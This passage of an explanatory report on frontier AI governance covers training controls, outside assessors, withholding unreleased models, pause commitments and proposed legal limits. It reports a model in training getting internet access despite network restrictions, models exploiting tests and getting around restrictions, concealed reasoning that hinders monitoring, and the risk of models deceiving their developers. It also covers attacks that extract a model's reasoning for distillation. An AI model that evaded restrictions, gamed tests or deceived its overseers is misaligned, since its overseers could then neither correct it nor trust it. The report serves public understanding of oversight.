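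The new controls were tested in September, when a model in training got limited internet access despite network restrictions. Isolation had failed again, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, but a monitor noticed the access and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, goes further than a review before internal use. It recommends that developers produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but the complexity of each new generation of models makes such rigour hard to achieve.

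Outsiders can do little to check any of this, because they can't test a model they can't use. OpenAI responded in November by agreeing to host assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI systems. Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

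OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The assessors get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, much more than outside testers usually receive. But employees often know about problems that were never written down, so the limits on conversations with them are a serious weakness.

### Models that staff think nobody should release

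On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting doubts at OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models. The doubts went beyond the safeguards for any one model. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were asking whether their companies should limit future advanced models to internal use, and whether they should keep training new ones. Some thought engineers could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop.

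Staff worried about both the concealed reasoning that makes the strongest models hard to monitor and the way developers train them. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to exploit the tests, including by getting around restrictions.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Anthropic's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company added that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new requirements that could delay releases.

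Anthropic's answer is correct, but someone could use it to argue either that a company may as well release a model that is dangerous whether or not it is released, or that the company should not have trained the model. Withholding a model still helps a great deal when the main danger is misuse by strangers, because it prevents them from using the model. It helps much less when the model might act against its developers, and may even increase the danger if the model is meanwhile given more work with access to the company's code and research.

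That work could include building the next model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a waiting period before a new model can help with this, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days, but he proposes that the law require 60 to 90, according to InfoCom.

Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise the companies are considering, in which they would offer the strongest models only through particular applications for business, science and mathematics. A mathematician could ask for a proof but not for help with a virus. This would preserve some of the benefits and reduce misuse, but a model that could deceive its own developers might deceive these users too.

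### How much time withholding buys

If a withheld system's abilities will soon be available elsewhere, withholding it only postpones the danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. In July, AISI estimated that the gap was four to seven months for cyber tasks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so these estimates suggested that an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between August and November.

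These estimates are averages for models that outsiders have been able to test, and a company's best unreleased model may be further ahead. A model may also match another on general tests but be much worse at the skill that makes the other dangerous, especially if its developer has removed some of the training data. Neither figure measures the lag in the ability to help with biological weapons, so the length of that lag is largely unknown.

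Withholding can lengthen the lag, because a released model helps others to catch up. Developers can train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A model's private reasoning is especially valuable for distillation. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract it succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But a model can also learn a good deal from the ordinary answers that every customer sees, and a developer can fully prevent copying from those only by not selling them.

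Most of the value of a short delay may depend on what defenders do with it. In the earlier worked case, which uses invented figures, a release added 40,000 expected deaths a year. Postponing it by four months would prevent about 13,000 of them, but would also delay any life-saving uses the system might have. If defenders used those months to make every later attack 10% less likely to succeed, that would prevent another 4,000 deaths a year, or 40,000 over ten years, which is three times as many as the delay itself prevents.

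Defenders can do the most about software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The companies in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and a fix can reach a browser or operating system within days. Four to seven months is probably enough to fix many of the worst flaws in widely used, well-maintained programs.

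A few months' warning is too short to replace the old control equipment in a country's power stations and water plants. OpenAI also lists weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have lasted for decades. The warning will not solve those either, though it may help the plants' owners decide which systems to disconnect or back up first.

Defenders against an epidemic could do even less. They could persuade more DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and they could perhaps buy masks, but they couldn't make a vaccine against a disease that nobody had yet designed. Even the COVID-19 vaccines took about a year. A developer would therefore need to withhold a model with dangerous biological abilities for years, and other developers would have to do the same.

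### When a rival releases first

A developer can withhold its own model but not anyone else's. Suppose the twelve companies whose policies METR compared all had the same dangerous capability, and each had a 90% chance of withholding it for a year. If they decided independently, the chance that all twelve would withhold it would be 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 28%. Even if each had a 99% chance of withholding it, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one released its model.

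OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, which also applied if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

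These clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. When anyone can already get dangerous help from an unguarded model, a second company's strict filters will stop few attackers but still inconvenience its honest customers. The argument is fair once the rival's model is on the market and really is as capable, but it is much weaker while the rival's release is only a prediction.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

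Critics object that every developer can then wait for another to pause first. If no company will pause without a large lead, and several are close together, none will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did. The promise to pause also lapses when competition is fiercest, which is when a company most needs it. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company that doesn't know how good its rivals' unreleased models are can easily persuade itself that its lead is too small for it to pause.

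Companies still showed some restraint after the promise was dropped. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But six weeks is only about a third of the four-month lead over open models, so Anthropic could wait that long without losing the lead. OpenAI complained that its pause had set it back and that it had no way of knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. None of these cases shows what a company would do if safety required a pause long enough to make it fall behind.

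In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives a more hopeful account of competition, a "Race to the Top" in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. The outside assessors are a partial example. Anthropic committed to them first, and OpenAI promised to match it within days, but then introduced a version that many researchers consider much narrower. Companies seem to copy practices that are visible and easy to adopt more readily than those that would make them lose their lead.

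### Proposals for joint limits

Under a joint limit, a developer could hold back without losing ground to the others. Amodei proposed a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He called for outside evaluators inside companies, for democratic governments and the industry to control the pace of development together, and for the United States to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. A staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, added pressure but can't bind any company.

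In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities had passed a limit and safeguards had not kept up. InfoCom reports that states could still pass stricter laws, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

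OpenAI published its own proposal for shared capability thresholds the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, because if people couldn't understand a system, even a well-intentioned one could escape their control. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build such a system than surrender control to it, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment. The proposal contains no figure for the limits. In Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman calls it "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

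| Proposal or agreement | What it asks for | Whom it binds in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September) | Internal controls and independent assessment | Six companies have promised to follow it, but nobody can enforce it in court |
| Amodei's essays (September and November) | Evaluators, mandatory tests, a waiting period, and a pace tied to safeguards | Nobody; Anthropic follows some of it by choice |
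| OpenAI's shared thresholds (November) | Proof of sufficient safeguards before each step up in capability | Nobody |
| Bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | A permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI | Nobody unless it becomes law |

None of these creates a legal duty yet. The closest thing to one comes from California's SB 53, under which a company that wrote a waiting period or a shared threshold into its published framework could face a penalty for ignoring it, at least until it amended the framework.

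Congress may act in 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders support legislation, though the White House may resist it. Donald Trump has argued that strict rules would let China catch up. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control and thinks slowing down is not enough. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

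An American limit would not cover the Chinese developers that publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Amodei proposes slowing them down by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and preventing distillation. If that worked, American companies could be more careful without losing their lead. But it would give Chinese developers less reason to cooperate on safety, and a limit that both countries accepted would provide far more time than a slightly longer lead. Recent decisions by Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba to weaken or withhold their models suggest that Chinese companies share at least some of the concern.

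### Power in a few hands

A company's own staff can still benefit from a system it withholds. Daily Sabah reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of an unreleased Claude model, and that an unreleased OpenAI model has helped prove hundreds of other results. These companies made the mathematics public. They would have less reason to share a method of predicting markets or influencing elections, or a list of flaws in their competitors' software.

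Altman warned in April that power could belong to a few companies that control superintelligence rather than be "held in a decentralized way by people", as quoted by TechRadar. He repeated the worry in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI earns money by giving people access to its models, so the argument suits its business. But the argument also applies to OpenAI as a holder of such models, and its validity doesn't depend on who raises it.

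Vetted access spreads the benefits more widely but leaves the company to choose who gets them. A hospital or a small country that it turns away may have no alternative. Secrecy also keeps the public and most governments from preparing for abilities they have never seen.

Giving a regulator the choice also concentrates power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI company Argil, complained that Amodei's plan depends entirely on trustworthy officials and that established companies would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the plan. His complaint supports letting courts review a regulator's decisions and publishing the reasons for them, but it is a poor reason to leave those decisions to a chief executive, who has a financial interest in them and whom voters can't remove.

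For most models, wide release is a reasonable way to keep power from concentrating in one place. It would be a terrible way to handle a system that could kill a tenth of humanity, because people who might use that ability would get it too. The people who hold such a system would still need close outside supervision, including inspectors with full access, a legal duty to disclose dangerous capabilities, and vetted use by public laboratories in more than one country. OpenAI's four assessors are a small start, but they are inside the company at its invitation, and no law requires it to let them stay.
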